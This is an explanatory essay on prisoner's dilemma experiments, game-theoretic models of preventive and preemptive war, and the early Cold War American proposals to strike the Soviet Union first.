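The dilemma was one of six experiments and analyses in Flood's report, most of which concerned bargaining. One was about the sale of a used car. If a dealer would buy a car for $500 and sell it for $700, an owner and a buyer who deal directly have $200 to divide, and splitting the difference gives a price of $600. This principle worked well enough in the experiments that Flood recommended adding it to the standard theory, which in general predicted only a range for the price. Flood also worked out how five people could fairly divide five parcels of goods that they valued differently, and how coalitions among them would affect the result. He found that bargainers did badly when they had trouble judging what an agreement was worth to them.

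Flood ran separate experiments on learning, which he reported in *On Game-Learning Theory and Some Decision-Making Experiments*. The players tried to improve their strategies over a long sequence of plays, and Flood compared their play with a mathematical model that two other researchers had developed to explain how rats learn in the laboratory.

In a popular version of the story, RAND's secretaries were the first people to play the prisoner's dilemma, and they embarrassed the theorists by cooperating. In Adam Curtis's BBC documentary series *The Trap* (2007), RAND's analysts try out Nash's games on their secretaries, who cooperate every time, and the analysts conclude that secretaries are unsuitable subjects. Prospect's review of the series, *Adam Curtis's paranoia* (2007), accused Curtis of misunderstanding a range of complex ideas, and the charge looks fair for his account of the secretaries.

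In a 1952 memorandum, Flood described an experiment he had run with two secretaries. The first could have a sum of money for herself, or the two could have a larger sum if they agreed on how to divide it. If the sums were $100 and $150, for example, splitting the extra $50 equally would give the first secretary $125 and the second $25. The secretaries instead divided the whole amount equally. When Flood asked about it, he learned that they had a "prior agreement to share all proceeds equally".

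The secretaries were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither could gain by betraying the other. If they failed to agree, the second would get nothing. The result contradicted Flood's bargaining principle, but it had little to do with whether people defect when they would gain by it. With the sums in the example, the first secretary would have given up $25 that she could have had for certain, which is more generous than anything Alchian or Williams did. The secretaries did cooperate, but the players in Flood and Dresher's dilemma were an economist and a mathematician, who insulted each other in writing and cooperated most of the time.

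### Why early experimenters disagreed

The mathematician Howard Raiffa also ran prisoner's dilemma experiments in 1950, independently of RAND, but didn't publish them. In their 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*, he and Duncan Luce conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate if they played the game repeatedly. Other researchers who had read Flood's memorandum soon tested more players, with discouraging results. *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Lave, 1960) discusses then-recent experiments in which players cooperated so little that the conjecture seemed to have no support.

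Lave got more cooperation by using different techniques and concluded that differences in technique explained most of the disagreement. Economists and psychologists had designed their experiments differently because they wanted to learn different things.

The small payments may have been part of the trouble. The experimenters who followed Flood paid their players real money, but according to Roth, some of what they saw made them doubt that such small sums were any different from imaginary ones. Someone who doesn't care about a fraction of a cent may get more enjoyment from beating the other player, and defecting is a good way to do that. Alchian was already watching the gap between his total and Williams's as closely as his total itself.

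The length of the game also matters. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 1965 book by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, describes experiments in which pairs of students played 300 rounds. Cooperation declined at first, as players who tried it found that their partners defected. It then recovered as many pairs settled into steady cooperation. An experimenter who stopped early could easily have concluded that people don't cooperate.

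### Does cooperation fade with experience?

Rapoport and Chammah's players were each learning about one opponent. A better test of whether people learn to reason backward from a known end is to have them play many short games, each with a new opponent. If they learn, defection should begin in earlier rounds as they play more games.

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found this pattern in 1986. Their subjects played 25 games of ten rounds each. At first, many failed to cooperate for long. They then learned to cooperate until near the end, and later began defecting earlier to act before opponents who had learned to do the same. Backward induction gives the same result, but these players reached it through experience, about a round at a time, without having to think through the whole argument.

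James Andreoni and John Miller got a different result in 1993. Their subjects also played a series of ten-round games, and if anything they cooperated for longer as the session went on. People who changed opponents after every round cooperated much less. In another version, subjects cooperated for longer when the experimenters told them they had an even chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat, as the reputation theory of Kreps and his coauthors predicts.

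In 1996, Cooper, DeJong and their colleagues tried to separate reputation from altruism as explanations for cooperation. Some of their subjects played 20 one-shot games, each against a new opponent. The matching kept a player's choices from affecting how later opponents treated them, so building a reputation was pointless. Other subjects played ten-round games. Cooperation in the one-shot games declined with practice, but players still cooperated roughly a fifth of the time in the second half of the session. Cooperation was more common in the ten-round games and dropped off near the end. Altruism alone can't explain why people cooperated more when they would meet again, and reputation alone can't explain why anyone cooperated in the one-shot games. Combining the two explained the results better, but not completely.

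By this stage the studies seemed to disagree about whether cooperation fades. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel largely resolved the disagreement by reanalyzing five earlier experiments and running a new one. In the new experiment, mutual cooperation always earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" games, a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22. In the "difficult" games, a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator 5, which increased both the temptation to defect and the loss from cooperating alone. Each subject played at least 20 games, all of four rounds or all of eight.

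They measured how favorable each game was to cooperation with nearly the same break-even probability that Cooper and colleagues had used. Here are the values, with the RAND game added for comparison:

| Game | Chance of a reciprocating opponent needed |
|---|---|
| Four rounds, difficult | 100% |
| Four rounds, easy | 41% |
| Eight rounds, difficult | 41% |
| Eight rounds, easy | 19% |
| RAND, 100 rounds | 2% for Alchian, 3% for Williams |

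Backward induction predicts constant defection in every row, but the players sometimes cooperated. They opened with cooperation most often in the easy eight-round game and least often in the difficult four-round game, with the other two in between. By this measure, the RAND game was far more favorable to cooperation than any of the four. Alchian and Williams's record would not have surprised anyone who had known to make the calculation in 1950.

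But experience changed play in the same direction in all four games. Players learned to cooperate up to some round, provided the other player did too, and then defect. Once a pair had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier with practice. The older studies had seemed to conflict because, in games favorable to cooperation, players were learning to cooperate in the opening rounds while also learning to defect sooner at the end. Average cooperation could rise or fall depending on which change was faster.

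If defection keeps moving earlier, cooperation should eventually disappear, but an ordinary laboratory session is too short to test this. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Andrew Mao, Lili Dworkin and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games online over 20 consecutive weekdays. The first defection moved earlier for several days, as in previous studies, but stopped moving after about a week. Around 40 percent of the players kept cooperating until late in the game as long as their opponents did, even though this cost them money. The others had no reason to defect much earlier, because they could expect to meet one of these cooperators fairly often.

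This experiment is probably the best available evidence on how experience affects play. Cooperation declines in the last rounds first and then in earlier ones, but if enough players keep cooperating, the decline stops well before the first round. The players had far more practice at this game than any head of government has had at managing a nuclear rivalry, and they still did not reach the equilibrium.

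How people learn also depends on how clearly they see the results of their choices. In 2006 Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Alvin Roth added random noise to the payoffs while leaving the averages unchanged and letting players see each other's moves. In repeated games, noise made it considerably harder for people to learn to cooperate. In one-shot games against a series of strangers, noise increased cooperation because it slowed the learning that normally leads people to defect. So an experiment with exact and immediate payoffs may overstate how much people would cooperate in a long relationship where the results of each move are hard to read.

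### Open endings and fast replies

People cooperate more when they don't know which round will be the last, as Nash expected. Pedro Dal Bó (2005) compared games of exactly four rounds with games that had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, which also last four rounds on average. Cooperation was higher in the games with no known end, and the difference was greatest in the later rounds, when players in the fixed games knew the end was near.

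Fast replies encourage cooperation even when everyone knows exactly when the game will end. Friedman and Oprea had people play for 60 seconds, with payoffs building up continuously and either player free to switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. In most versions the median pair cooperated about 90 percent of the time. When the experimenters divided the same minute into eight rounds, cooperation fell to less than half that level, and in one-shot games it was close to zero. A player who defects early gains little if the other can answer within a second. A surprise attack that destroys most of the enemy's weapons is more like the one-shot game, because it is meant to prevent an effective reply.

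### Other people and larger sums

Most of these subjects were students or online workers, and the results may depend on who is playing. Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange (2013) had students and prison inmates in Germany play a one-shot dilemma. The students cooperated 37 percent of the time and the inmates 56 percent. Applying one group's figure to another would be unwise, and none of these experimenters had access to generals or presidents.

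The small sums are a bigger worry, because an American student can afford to be generous with a few dollars. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) studied *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which the last two contestants each choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The average jackpot was worth over $20,000, and contestants chose to split 53 percent of the time. They cooperated most when the jackpot was small by the show's standards, even when it would have been large in a laboratory.

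The show gives players slightly less reason to defect than Flood and Dresher's game, because a contestant who expects the other to steal loses nothing by splitting. The contestants also talked to each other before choosing, and they chose in front of a television audience, so stealing could hurt their reputations. Still, some contestants cooperated even when large sums were at stake. In the final round at RAND, both players defected over about a cent.

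## Formal arguments for and against striking first

The reasons for cooperating in a repeated game may not apply to a surprise nuclear attack, so an adviser would need a model of the attack itself. Three simple models can lead to opposite advice for a government facing the same enemy, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the government wants.

### Better now than later

The better-now-than-later argument hardly needs game theory. Let *L*₀ be the loss a country expects from a war it starts now, *L*₁ the loss from a war after the enemy has built up its forces, and *p* the probability that the later war happens. Starting a war now has the lower expected loss if

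$$L_0 < p\,L_1.$$

Suppose that war now would do 10 units of harm and a later war 50, by whatever measure the government cares about. The government should then attack if the probability of a later war is above 20 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but with any such numbers a small difference in the estimated risk can reverse the advice. Someone who puts the risk at 15 percent should wait and someone who puts it at 25 percent should attack, and it's hard to see how anybody in 1950 could have told those two risks apart.

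Someone who thinks war is inevitable sets *p* at 100 percent. Striking first is then preferable even if the later war would be only slightly worse, since a loss of 49 now is better than a loss of 50 later. A less confident person can reach the same conclusion by adding up small risks. If the chance of war is 2 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes 20 percent in the twelfth year.

The inequality also holds only if a strike would end the threat. If it would remove only half of the later danger, the threshold doubles to 40 percent. If it would remove less than a fifth, attacking is a mistake even when the later war is certain, because the country loses 10 by striking and avoids a loss of less than 10. This was a practical worry in 1949, when the Joint Chiefs' committee doubted that atomic bombing would defeat the Soviet Union.

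The government can also change *p*, the risk of a later war. Suppose that risk is 30 percent if the government does nothing, but 10 percent if it spends 2 on alliances and bombers. The expected loss is 10 from attacking, 15 from doing nothing, and 7 from deterrence, including the 2 spent. An adviser who compares attacking only with doing nothing will recommend attacking, even though deterrence has a lower expected loss.

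### Why the two sides don't make a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) points out that the usual argument for preventive war doesn't explain why the rising and declining countries fail to make a deal. The rising country doesn't want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions. War harms both sides, so some division of whatever is in dispute would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon argues that they don't agree on one because the rising country can't bind itself to keep the agreement once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

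Suppose a country has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 40 percent chance from next year on. Everything in dispute is worth 1 in total, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Fighting today is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the declining country. If it waits, its rival could expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from a war, so the declining country would have to concede that much and keep 0.52. Both countries would prefer a permanent split of 0.7 for the declining country and 0.3 for the rival to a war today, but next year the rival would have no reason to settle for 0.3. The rival could hand over everything this year, but one good year isn't worth much to a government that plans for the long run, so the declining country attacks.

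Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives a condition for this. If the declining country's chance of winning will fall by Δ, and war destroys a share *d* of what is in dispute, then patient governments will fight if

$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

With a fall of 40 percentage points, attacking is worthwhile only if war would destroy less than about 29 percent. If war would destroy half, no fall is large enough. The argument is therefore very hard to apply to a war fought with hydrogen bombs on both sides, but easier to apply to the years of the atomic monopoly, when a leader might have expected most of the destruction to happen in the Soviet Union and not counted it as a loss.

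In Fearon's model, the declining country attacks because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept from a stronger rival, not because it expects the rival to attack. Showing that war was not inevitable therefore doesn't fully refute the case for preventive war, since the "later loss" could be a bad peace. The rising country can remove the motive by limiting its own growth in a way the declining country can verify. Fearon is cautious about how often this motive causes a war by itself. He thinks that in 1914 it mainly made German leaders more willing to risk one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to a country about to develop superintelligent AI.

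Powell adds a motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a war that eliminated the enemy would end the expense. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which Eisenhower worried that an endless burden of this kind "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. If neither side gains an advantage by rearming and attacking first, at least one of them will prefer war when it would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they would otherwise spend on arms forever. For two countries that spent a tenth of their resources on arms, war would have to destroy less than a tenth to meet this condition, and a nuclear war would probably destroy more.

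These models appeared long after the early Cold War, so nobody in Washington under Truman could have consulted them. They show how much a careful version of the argument has to assume.

### Attack as a dominant strategy

If the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, with waiting as cooperation and attacking as defection, then attacking is the dominant strategy. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so the probability of an enemy attack does not affect the choice.

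This argument is far more aggressive than the better-now-than-later argument, since it implies that a government should attack even if it is certain that the enemy never will. The economist Alexander Field explains in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (2014) that the military balance makes little difference either. A stronger country can argue for striking to crush its enemy, and a weaker one for striking before it loses its weapons.

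Field also reports that advocates of attacking often defined victory as keeping a larger share of one's people and economy than the enemy kept. Carl Kaysen, who drew up a plan for an American first strike during the Berlin crisis of 1961, gave an example of this thinking, in which the United States had "somehow or other" won if it lost 30 percent of its people and the communist countries lost 60 percent. Someone who defines victory this way may well prefer a successful attack to peace, as the dilemma requires, but most people would not.

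Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Promises of future cooperation don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the other may be killed first. Fearon then shows that no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two countries' combined costs of attacking, measured as shares of what is in dispute. If striking first raises the chance from 30 to 70 percent, for instance, no settlement can hold when those costs total less than 40 percent of what is in dispute.

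Striking first can raise the chance of winning by at most 1, from 0 to 1. So if the two sides' combined losses would exceed the whole value of what is in dispute, as they would in most all-out exchanges of hydrogen bombs, even an enormous first-strike advantage is not enough to make one side or the other want to attack under every possible settlement. The condition is easier to meet if a first strike would leave the victim unable to hit back, since the attacker would then lose little. Fearon doubts that leaders have often believed the advantage was so large. Even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not reason that one side would always want to attack however the dispute was settled.

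### The fear of surprise attack

Two people can end up shooting each other even if both would rather not. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

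Here the best outcome for both is peace:

| | Enemy waits | Enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Strike** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the enemy will wait with probability *q*, waiting earns 3*q* on average and striking earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Waiting is better if *q* is greater than one half. Both sides waiting and both sides striking are Nash equilibria. These are the payoffs from Schelling's example on a different scale.

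This is a model of preemptive attack and does not support preventive war. In it, a government that trusted the enemy to wait would have no reason to strike, however strong the enemy was becoming.

Schelling wanted to know whether small fears could feed on each other until they caused a war. He supposed that each side had some known chance of striking even when it ought to wait, perhaps through a mistake or an irrational leader. The decision to wait is then only a decision to try to wait. A government's average payoffs are as follows:

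| Decisions | 20% chance of an unwanted strike by each side | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both decide to wait | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| It strikes, the enemy decides to wait | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Both decide to strike | 1 | 1 |
| It decides to wait, the enemy strikes | 0.2 | 0.8 |

When the risk is 20 percent, waiting is still the best reply to an enemy who decides to wait. If the risk on either side goes above 50 percent, both sides strike. At 80 percent, for example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and striking is best whatever the enemy does. Below 50 percent, the two sides' fears add nothing to the original risk, because both can see that it is too small to justify a strike and that the other side can see this too. Rational players who know the risks therefore don't gradually frighten each other into war.

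Fearon also finds it implausible that two countries would fail to reach the peaceful outcome if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. But Schelling did find that fear could build up once he added imperfect warning systems. An officer who demands less evidence before reporting an attack will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. If the enemy seems more likely to attack, it makes sense to demand less evidence. Doing so raises the chance of launching by mistake, which gives the enemy a reason to lower its own standard of evidence, so both sides become more dangerous even though each is acting sensibly. If the two sides were equally likely to attack deliberately, and had to have identical warning systems, both would be better off with none.

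A country can gain by making its own weapons less capable of surprise attack. Suppose the enemy has a 60 percent chance of striking by mistake. Striking first earns 1.4 on average and waiting earns 1.2, so the country strikes. The enemy expects this and strikes too, and each earns 1. If the country had visibly given up the ability to achieve surprise, striking would earn it only 1 whatever the enemy did, less than the 1.2 it would average by waiting. A purely military adviser would be unlikely to recommend this, since it looks like disarming in front of a dangerous enemy.

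Here is how the three models' advice compares at different levels of risk, using the illustrative payoffs above:

| Chance of an enemy attack | Better now than later | Prisoner's dilemma | Surprise-attack model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait | Strike | Wait |
| 30% | Strike | Strike | Wait |
| 60% | Strike | Strike | Strike |

The better-now-than-later column gives the chance of an attack at some later date, while the other two give the chance that the enemy is attacking now.

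### What Schelling thought theory could not supply

A government can use Schelling's model to calculate how likely the enemy must be to wait for waiting to be its own better choice, but not to estimate how likely the enemy actually is to wait. Schelling also didn't think that deduction alone could settle what the players would do. A player in a zero-sum game can choose well without reaching any understanding with the opponent, but players with some interests in common have to read each other's intentions. Schelling argued that nobody can deduce what two people will understand from each other's moves, any more than they can prove that a joke is funny. Even advice on how to play well therefore has to rest partly on experiments.

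Schelling cited Flood's 100-round game as a good example because the players could bargain over how to share the money only through the moves that earned it.

In a preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling wrote that he had been wrong to hope that game theory would be redirected toward practical problems, since most game theorists had stayed with the mathematics. He still thought elementary theory was useful. He had been surprised to learn that John Strachey, a British politician who had served in the government responsible for postwar defense, had not understood until he read the book that conflict and common interest could be inseparable. Helping policymakers understand this is a modest use of game theory, but an important one in a nuclear rivalry.

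### Did rationality require an attack?

Field goes further than Schelling and argues that game theory recommended attacking, given its usual assumption that players are rational and "self-regarding". This assumption requires them to prefer more material goods to fewer and life to death. For such players, he says, nuclear rivalry is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's weapons or its will to retaliate.

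Field also argues that a self-regarding victim would never retaliate. Suppose an American submarine commander learns that a Soviet attack has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and has orders to fire missiles that will kill thirty million people. Firing won't bring anybody back, and there will be no later round in which a reputation for retaliating could be useful. If both governments know this, neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate. Since neither attacked, Field concludes that their leaders were not purely rational and self-regarding. He thinks people have inhibitions about striking first and urges to punish those who do, and that both are partly a product of evolution.

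The political scientist Frank Zagare disputes nearly all of this in *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018), beginning with Field's claim that von Neumann saw the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. He also objects that moving first gives no advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version, the players choose at the same time. If one chooses first and the other sees the choice, both still defect and each gets 2.

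Zagare is right about this, but his point weakens Field's argument less than he suggests. The dilemma does imply that each government should attack, because attacking is dominant, but not that it should hurry to attack before the other side does. Someone could still use the dilemma to recommend an attack, but would need another model to recommend attacking today instead of tomorrow.

Zagare's complaint about Field's definition of rationality is stronger. In standard game theory, a rational player can want anything, provided the wants are consistent. A president who is horrified by killing millions of foreigners can be rational. Field defends his definition by arguing that if the theory allows people to want anything, no behavior could count against it. He has a point, since nobody can derive predictions from the theory until the payoffs are specified. But his own definition doesn't produce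 the payoffs he needs. People who care only about their goods and their lives may still prefer peace to the most successful nuclear attack, because an attack puts both at risk. Schelling's surprise-attack game could describe two entirely selfish governments, and waiting can be rational for both.

### Zagare's deterrence game

Zagare gives two countries with prisoner's-dilemma preferences a chance to retaliate, to show that even they could be deterred. Both first choose, at the same time, whether to wait or attack. If both wait there is peace, and if both attack there is war. If only one attacks, the other can retaliate, which brings war, or give in, which brings victory for the attacker. As in the dilemma, each country prefers victory (4) to peace (3), peace to war (2), and war to defeat (1).

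Zagare's full table has four strategies for each side. Two of them begin with an attack and always lead to the same payoffs, so they appear here as one:

| | B waits, would give in | B waits, would retaliate | B attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits, would give in** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A waits, would retaliate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The analysis starts with the last decision, the victim's response to an attack. The victim gets 2 by retaliating and 1 by giving in, so it retaliates. Both countries can foresee this, so they know that attacking a waiting enemy will bring a war worth 2 instead of a victory worth 4. Peace is worth 3, so each prefers to wait if the other waits. Both countries waiting, ready to retaliate, is therefore an equilibrium. Game theorists call it subgame perfect because each country would want to carry out its threat if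 attacked. The only other subgame perfect equilibrium is for both to attack at once, which leaves both worse off than peace.

The case for waiting is stronger than Zagare makes it. Once retaliation is certain, attacking earns 2 whatever the enemy does. Waiting earns 3 if the enemy waits and 2 if the enemy attacks, so it can't do worse than attacking. Waiting is the better choice if there is even a 1 percent chance that the enemy will wait.

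But in the game, war is worth the same to a country whether it strikes first, second or at the same moment as the enemy, and an attack never destroys the weapons the victim needs to retaliate. Field's argument was about attacks that might destroy those weapons.

One can put this possibility into Zagare's game by supposing that the victim manages to retaliate with probability *r*, and by treating the ranks as amounts. Attacking a waiting enemy then earns 2*r* + 4(1 − *r*), or 4 − 2*r*. This is more than the 3 from peace if *r* is less than one half, and attacking becomes a dominant strategy. If *r* is greater than one half, waiting is best when the chance that the enemy will wait is greater than

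$$\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

| Chance that the victim retaliates | When to wait |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Never |
| 60% | If the enemy is at least 67% likely to wait |
| 67% | If the enemy is at least 50% likely to wait |
| 90% | If the enemy is at least 11% likely to wait |
| 100% | If there is any chance that the enemy will wait |

Much of the disagreement between Field and Zagare is therefore about the odds of retaliation. If the odds are low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Field is right about what players with these preferences would do. If they are fairly high, the game has the same structure as Schelling's surprise-attack game. If retaliation is certain, the game is Zagare's. The exact percentages depend on the payoffs, but only unusual payoffs would change the general pattern.

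Zagare does consider victims who might not retaliate. In earlier work, he and Marc Kilgour found that peace could still be an equilibrium when neither country was sure the other would retaliate. He also accepts that deterrence between rational countries can be fragile.

### A pointless revenge

Field's example of the submarine commander also contradicts his claim that the two countries were playing a prisoner's dilemma. If, as in that example, retaliating is pointless or makes things even worse for the victim, then the victim can't prefer war to defeat, but a prisoner's dilemma requires that preference.

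Zagare points out that the commander belongs in the game of chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides. Victory is worth 4, peace 3, defeat 2 and war 1. A country that moves first in this game should attack, because the other will accept defeat rather than go to war. Zagare suspects that if any game lay behind the calls to strike first, it was chicken. He also accuses Schelling of inconsistency for assuming that leaders are rational when a threat deters them but may be irrational when they have to carry one out.

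Field similarly complains that deterrence in general requires each side to believe that it is rational and the other is not, and they can't both be right. But neither side has to be certain that the other is irrational. If the victim in chicken retaliates with probability *r*, attacking earns 4 − 3*r* on average, so a one-in-three chance of retaliation makes peace as good as attacking. With more realistic stakes, a much smaller chance would be enough. If a nuclear war is a hundred times as bad, compared with peace, as a victory is good, a chance of about 1 percent will deter a rational attacker. This resembles the finding by Kreps and his coauthors that a small doubt about an opponent can sustain cooperation in a long game, though the game here is short.

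Such a doubt has many possible grounds. A victim may retaliate out of anger, or because officers follow their orders without asking what good it will do. A government can also try to remove the choice in advance. Field writes that American generals resisted flexible war plans partly because they thought flexibility would weaken deterrence.

Field is probably right that deterrence depends on people or procedures that wouldn't stop to calculate after an attack. But it doesn't follow that refraining from an attack was irrational, and he is wrong to claim that it was. A selfish and perfectly rational government can refrain because it thinks the other side might retaliate, or because it never wanted a war.

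His best historical case is the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Kennedy did not attack even though American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with only four operational long-range missiles. Something other than calculation may have held Kennedy back, but Kaysen himself estimated that a first strike might kill between five and thirteen million Americans. A president who cared only about American lives could have refused for that reason alone.

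Zagare also allows that neither superpower may have wanted to overturn the existing order, in which case there was nothing to deter. We can't infer from the absence of a nuclear war whether leaders feared retaliation, felt that attacking was wrong or preferred things as they were. We can't learn this from game theory either, because whoever builds the model has to assume the leaders' preferences.

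## The documents: who urged preventive war, and on what reasoning

Between 1946 and 1954, the Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union gave their reasons in memoranda, speeches and newspaper interviews. Most were military officers, and their reasoning drew much more on ideas about bombing than on game theory.

Some advocates wanted a war whatever the Soviet Union did. Others wanted an ultimatum, which makes a demand and sets a deadline, so the enemy can still avoid war by giving in. Still others proposed a conditional threat, a looser warning that war may follow if the enemy does something or refuses to do it. A proposal's form doesn't always reveal its purpose, since someone who wants a war can issue an ultimatum that no government would accept. But people who write about this period often call all three "preventive war", which makes its advocates look more numerous than they were.

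The main proposals from inside the government appear in Field's article and in Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000):

| Date | Advocate | Proposal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | General Leslie Groves | Destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons | War, put hypothetically |
| December 1947 | Bikini evaluation board | Be ready to strike before an enemy can do serious damage | Unclear |
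| April 1948 | Admiral Ralph Ofstie | Fight a mostly nuclear preventive war | War |
| August 1950 | Navy Secretary Francis Matthews | Be willing to start a war to compel cooperation | War or threat |
| 1950 | General Orvil Anderson | Bomb Soviet atomic sites | War |
| Spring 1953 | Doolittle committee | Give the Soviet Union two years to come to terms | Ultimatum |
| August 1953 | Air Force study | Much the same as the Doolittle committee | Ultimatum |
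| May 1954 | Joint Chiefs' Advanced Study Group | Consider provoking a war soon | War |

### Groves and the Bikini report

Groves, who had run the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, wrote in his 1946 memorandum that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country make or possess atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If any other country started making them, the United States would destroy that country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. This is preventive in the strict sense, because Groves didn't suppose that anyone was about to attack. But he was describing what a ruthless country would do, and the passage doesn't single out the Soviet Union. He also didn't estimate how likely a later war was or how bad it would be.

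In 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and a board under Karl Compton, the president of MIT, spent more than a year evaluating the results. In its final report of December 1947, which went to President Truman, the board warned that atomic bombs, combined with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". Because an enemy could launch such an attack without warning, the board thought offensive measures would be the only generally effective defense. It wanted the country to revise its definition of aggression so that American forces could act first.

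The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider striking first. They bracketed the passages on it and said in a cover letter that the decision was a political one for him to make. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, attached his own letter explaining what the bracketed passages would involve. Congress would pass a law redefining aggression and "incipient attack", and the president, after consulting the cabinet, would have a duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Gentile points out that "retaliation" here could only mean attacking first.

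Gentile counts this as a proposal for preventive war, but that depends on what "incipient attack" means. The board was asking for authority to preempt if the phrase means Soviet bombers loading for a raid, and for preventive war if it means a Soviet factory building bombs. The phrase suggests something closer to preemption, so the report is weaker evidence of support for preventive war than it first seems. The proposed law would still have been dangerous, because a president with a legal duty to strike on early signs of an attack would be under pressure to act on poor evidence. Schelling later showed how such pressure can make both sides more likely to launch by mistake.

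The vagueness may have been deliberate. Gentile thinks leaders were often cryptic on the subject because Americans liked to believe that their country never attacked first. The Joint Chiefs were cryptic in a February 1947 memorandum about preparing industry for war, writing that the country might need to recognize early that a war was "practically at hand", and that entering it early would bring important military advantages.

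### Anderson and the air-power argument

Orvil Anderson gave the fullest version of the officers' reasoning. He was the main author of an official 1947 report on the bombing of Japan, and from that year he ran the Air War College, where he often lectured on strategy. He claimed that most of the bombers in any large attack would reach their targets, so fighters and guns couldn't protect American cities. The only real defense, he argued, was to destroy the enemy's air power at its source before the enemy used it. He therefore considered such an attack defensive. In the words of the 1947 report, an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction.

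This reasoning was older than the atomic bomb. Gentile traces it to the air-power theorists of the 1920s and 1930s, such as Giulio Douhet in Italy and Billy Mitchell in the United States. He also quotes Anderson's summary of it, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit," from an interview Gentile dates to September 1943. If that date is right, Anderson had settled on the principle before von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book on game theory.

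Anderson's definition is weak because it depends on the word "intended", and he offered no way to tell an aggressive force from a defensive one. Countries build bombers for several reasons, including fear of other countries' bombers. By his definition, Soviet leaders could have called the American bomber force an overt act of war and claimed that attacking it was self-defense.

Other officers made similar arguments. In 1947, Dale Smith argued in the Air Force's professional journal for sending bombers on one-way missions over the Soviet Union, and wrote that the best defense was "the first offense in force". A year later, Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wanted to "enlighten" the public about atomic dangers so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack. Ofstie, who had served as an adviser to the Bikini board, strongly advocated a nuclear preventive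 war in a classified memorandum to the Navy's General Board in April 1948. He also hinted that he would support a preemptive surprise attack with biological weapons if there was evidence that the Soviet Union meant to use them first.

According to History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006), Anderson told a newspaper reporter in 1950 that, given the order, he could break up "Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. The Air Force removed him from his post. His one-week estimate was far more optimistic than the Joint Chiefs' plans, which assumed that a war with the Soviet Union would be total.

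Matthews had spoken shortly before, at the Boston Navy Yard in August 1950, two months into the Korean War. He said the United States should declare its willingness to pay any price for a peaceful world, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Field quotes his best-remembered phrase, that the country would become the first "aggressor for peace". Matthews seems to have thought that the Soviet Union was the obstacle to a peaceful world and that America might have to remove it, which is a different argument from Anderson's about bombers. Since he talked about compelling cooperation, one can read the speech as threatening a war that the Soviet Union could have avoided by cooperating, though he didn't say what cooperation would require.

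### The proposals of 1953 and 1954

The next proposals reached Eisenhower in 1953. That spring, a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, recommended giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk global nuclear war. The deadline would have fallen in 1955, close to the end of the window for preventive war that *NSC 68* implied. An Air Force study made a similar argument that August.

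The committee presumably wanted a settlement, or at least wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame for refusing one. An ultimatum would have been a strange choice if its main aim had been to win a war, because it gave up surprise and gave the Soviet Union two years to disperse its bombers and build more bombs.

In May 1954 the Advanced Study Group, which worked for the Joint Chiefs, recommended that the United States consider "deliberately precipitating war with the Soviet Union in the near future". This is the clearest case on the list because the group proposed no ultimatum that the Soviet Union could have accepted to avoid war. Field says advocates became less open about their views after 1954, although three members of the Gaither Committee, which advised Eisenhower on defense, raised the idea again in the fall of 1957.

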